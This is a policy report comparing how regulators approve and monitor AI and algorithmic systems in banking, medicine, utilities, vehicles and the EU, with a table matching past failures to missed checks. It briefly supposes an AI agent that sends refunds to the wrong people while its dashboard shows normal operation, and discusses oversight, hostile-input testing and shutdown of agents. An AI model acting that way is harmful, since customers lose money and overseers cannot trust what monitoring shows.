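Validating an agent once before launch is less informative than doing the same for a credit model, because an agent's answers vary and its supplier may change the underlying model. The OCC's suggested tests include hostile inputs and checks on whether similar prompts produce different behaviour, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*.

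The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene while the agent acts on its own. The difference matters most for actions that are hard to reverse. If an agent makes 50 payments a minute and the person watching needs two minutes to notice a fault and stop it, 100 payments will have gone out by then.

The OCC also asks whether reviewers have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action. It warns that clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. Even a reviewer with the necessary expertise, information and authority can fail because of an interruption like the one at the London medical practice.

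The framework also covers agents that take wrong actions while appearing to work normally. A bank's technical dashboard might show that an agent is online, answering within a second and producing no error messages, while it sends refunds to the wrong people. Monitoring therefore has to cover the agent's actions as well as its technical performance. The OCC also suggests keeping records that would let a bank reconstruct significant actions.

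None of this is mandatory. Banks don't have to use the framework to assess themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that examiners may refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, so it may still affect banks' behaviour.

Examiners were already asking similar questions before it came out. In October 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters that the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC were asking banks what limits they put on agents, how they monitored and approved agents' actions, and whether they could trace agents' decisions. The regulators also asked how banks could shut agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies declined to comment.

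### International and British standards for banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final guidance on 15 October 2026, but it has no power to make rules for banks. The FSB (2026) described its June draft as a "menu" of 12 sound practices that firms could apply. According to PYMNTS, four cover governance of the whole firm, and the other eight cover an AI system from its first assessment to its retirement.

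The FSB wants firms to assess each use of AI at the start and again later, and to match testing and monitoring to its importance and risk. How much human oversight a system gets should also depend on its autonomy, its complexity and how well people can explain it, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). If a firm can't reasonably use a more explainable system, it should consider compensating controls. For example, a bank that can't explain a fraud model's scores might require a second, independent sign of fraud before it freezes an account.

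The advice on agents is unsettled. In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to them. By the final version in October, it had dropped the idea and warned that agents don't reason like people, as CNA reported. A manager can often expect a new employee to fill the gaps in a vague instruction with common sense, but expecting the same of an agent could be dangerous.

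The Financial Stability Board's sound practices for AI adoption largely summarise what leading firms already do, so following them is unlikely to require much more of those firms. The law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they aren't binding (*The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, Mondaq). That influence could help international banks, which might otherwise face different expectations in every country.

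Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published model risk principles in 2023 and has applied them since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It expects these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. It also expects them to consider applying the principles to important rule-based algorithms that don't count as models, which the US guidance doesn't ask for. These are supervisory expectations, but UK regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

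### Medical devices and plans for changing them

Approval is much stricter for medical devices than for banks' models. A manufacturer generally can't sell a new AI-enabled device in the United States until the FDA has authorised it for a stated intended use, although the lowest-risk devices are often exempt. A significant change to the device may require another submission.

This creates a problem for learned models, because their developers often want to retrain them on new data. If every retraining required months of review, hospitals might be left using an outdated version. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. Guidance that the FDA issued in December 2024 describes three parts of such a plan:

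- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in adult brain scans and plans to retrain it on scans from newer machines. Its protocol might require testing the retrained version on 2,000 scans from three hospitals that supplied no training data. The retrained version must find at least 92% of bleeds overall and at least 90% on each brand of scanner; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The protocol tests each brand separately because learning from the new scanners could make the software worse on old ones, a risk the company might describe in its risk assessment.

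If the new version finds 94% of bleeds overall but only 86% on one older brand, the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't use the plan to extend the software to children, because that would change the intended use. The authorised plan is binding, although the FDA's guidance on how to write one is not. The company needs a new authorisation to make a significant change outside the plan.

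A change plan that required tests of existing features would have helped in a case like Waymo's, where a software update affected a feature that had worked before. It would do much less about changes outside the manufacturer's control. When Clalit's laboratories switched to a new blood-test kit, the model itself had not changed, so a change plan would not have required retesting it.

### Checks inside the hospital

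In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request didn't create a duty to monitor. Manufacturers have to handle complaints and report certain harms, but a hospital that never compares a device's output with its patients' outcomes may not notice errors to report.

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI the same month. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for their AI tools, assess the tools' risks and biases, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It covers a wider range of AI tools than the FDA does, including administrative software that isn't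 a medical device.

Hospitals can approve a tool more cautiously by releasing it in stages. A hospital might first run a sepsis model silently and compare its scores with patients' outcomes, as researchers did at Mass General Brigham. It could then show alerts on two wards and measure how staff respond before using the model everywhere. The hospital should write down in advance what result would stop the release. Otherwise, staff who have spent six months installing the tool may be tempted to explain away a poor result.

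A hospital with few sepsis cases may need months of silent testing to collect enough of them, and patients get no benefit from the tool during that time. A hospital should therefore spend longer on the silent stage for a tool that could delay treatment than for one that only sorts appointment letters.

### Power, water and vehicles

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance with four principles for AI in operational technology. The first is to understand AI, including its risks and how developers should build it securely. The second is to consider whether a particular use of AI in the plant is justified. The third is to set up governance and testing, and the fourth is to build in safety and security, with human oversight and ways to fall back to normal operation.

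These principles come in a sensible order, since the cheapest way to avoid an AI controller's errors is not to use one where the plant doesn't need it. Suppose a waterworks could save $15,000 a year by letting a learned model adjust its chlorine dose, but would have to spend $40,000 a year on extra sensors and tests to do it safely. A simple controller would be the better choice. But the agencies' principles are not binding, so the plant could use the model without the extra sensors and tests and save the $15,000, unless another law or its licence prevents it.

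The North American power grid has binding reliability standards, although regulators didn't write them for AI. The standards were voluntary at the time of the August 2003 blackout. The task force that investigated it recommended making them mandatory, with penalties, and Congress did so in 2005.

One standard now requires grid operators to have a monitor that alerts control-room staff when their alarm software has failed, a warning FirstEnergy's operators didn't get. Another standard requires companies to record the approved software on their important control systems and authorise changes to it. They must check the systems with the greatest potential impact for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

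A check every 35 days would have found Two Sigma's altered parameters far sooner than the 21 months it took. But it could have missed the old code on Knight's eighth server, because Knight started installing the update only five days before the failure. The right interval depends on how quickly a system can do damage, so regulators have reason to be cautious about copying an interval from one industry to another.

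The United States has no general requirement for federal approval of driverless cars before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, but this duty starts only after someone has found the defect. California also requires permits for driverless testing and for commercial use. The state can suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026.

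### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, legally requires much of the cycle for uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As passed, the Act also classes many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. It doesn't list trading algorithms, so these requirements wouldn't apply to a case like Two Sigma's.

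Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must manage its risks, document and test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and have its compliance assessed. Once the system is on the market, the provider must collect information on how it performs. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the original assessment, an exception similar to the FDA's change plans. The organisation using the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. Fines can reach €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

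These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Existing banking and medical-device law continues to apply. The delay gives companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to finish the technical details, but it also leaves the most comprehensive binding version of the cycle untested in practice.

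### Principles and binding rules

One argument for principles over binding rules is that the technology changes quickly. A rule requiring banks to validate every model once a year would check a stable model with little influence too often, and an agent whose supplier updates it every month too rarely. The OCC describes its framework as a living document that it will revise as the technology changes, which is usually much faster than amending a binding rule.

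Rules can also divert attention from serious risks. *Fed Issues New Principles To Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes new instructions for Fed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not give "excessive attention" to procedures and documentation that don't pose such a risk. If a bank has three validators and 150 models, a rule that requires a 60-page report on each model could leave nobody with time to examine the ten that matter. Excessive caution can also be harmful, because a firm that doesn't adopt AI may be worse at detecting cyber threats, according to the FSB's final report as quoted by PYMNTS.

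Supporters of stronger rules can point to cases where a procedural failure preceded the financial risk. Knight had no written requirement for a second person to check an installation. An examiner might reasonably have regarded that as a gap in the paperwork on 31 July 2012, but it led to a loss of more than $460 million by the following morning. At Two Sigma, someone used access to a database to alter 14 models, and that access would also have looked like a minor technical matter beforehand.

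Guidance is easy to neglect when following it is inconvenient. The 2011 US guidance on model risk had been in force for about nine months when JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which had breached its value-at-risk limit, adopted a faulty model that brought its reported risk back under the limit. According to FedScoop, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged banking regulators in 2026 to reverse policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

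Binding rules have failed too. The market-access rule already applied to Knight in 2012, and Citigroup was subject to detailed trading rules when it sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in 2022. In both cases, regulators could punish the firm afterwards, but the rules hadn't ensured that its controls worked. A legal duty to have "appropriate" controls may have little effect if nobody checks them until something goes wrong.

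The grid standards suggest that separating narrow duties from harder judgements is more useful than separating principles from rules. A duty to monitor the alarm software, or to compare a control system with its approved version every 35 days, is easy for an inspector to check and doesn't depend on how the software works. It would make as much sense for an agent as for a program written in 2003. Regulators could make such duties binding without tying companies to current technology, and leave harder judgements, such as how accurate a credit model has to be, to principles. But a narrow duty covers only the failures its drafters had in mind, and no rule about alarm software would have revealed that Epic's model predicted sepsis too late.

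### The main cases against the requirements

The table matches each failure with the step most likely to have caught it. For Knight and Citigroup, regulators found that the missing check could have prevented the failure. The other entries are inferences from how the failures happened, and in several cases the check would have helped only if staff had acted on what it revealed. Where a requirement was introduced after the failure, the organisation did not break it.

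| Case | Step that could have caught it | Closest requirement now | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Re-approval: compare all eight servers with the approved version | US market-access rule | Yes, and it was in 2012 |
| Two Sigma, 2021–23 | Re-approval: review each change to a live model's parameters | Investment advisers' general legal duties | Yes, but they don't prescribe this check |
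| JPMorgan, 2012 | Validation: test the new value-at-risk model against the old one | SR 26-2 | No |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Approval: require a hard limit on the total value of a sale | UK rules on algorithmic trading | Yes, and they were in 2022 |
| Zillow, 2021 | Approval: cap the number of unsold homes | None of the bank guidance covers a property company | No |
| Customers' agents in bank accounts, 2026 | Stated purpose: separate permissions for an agent | OCC framework, which mentions risks from outside agents | No |
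| Epic's sepsis model at Michigan | Validation: test early predictions on local patients | Joint Commission guidance | No |
| Drug-theft software at Erlanger, 2025 | Validation: plant false discrepancies in a test copy | Joint Commission guidance | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Validation: simulate a collision that leaves a person under the car | California's permit rules | Yes, but they don't prescribe this test |
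| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Re-approval: test the new prediction method with existing features | Federal recall duty | Yes, but only after a defect appears |
| FirstEnergy's alarms, 2003 | Monitoring: warn staff that the alarm software has failed | North American grid standards | Yes, but not in 2003 |
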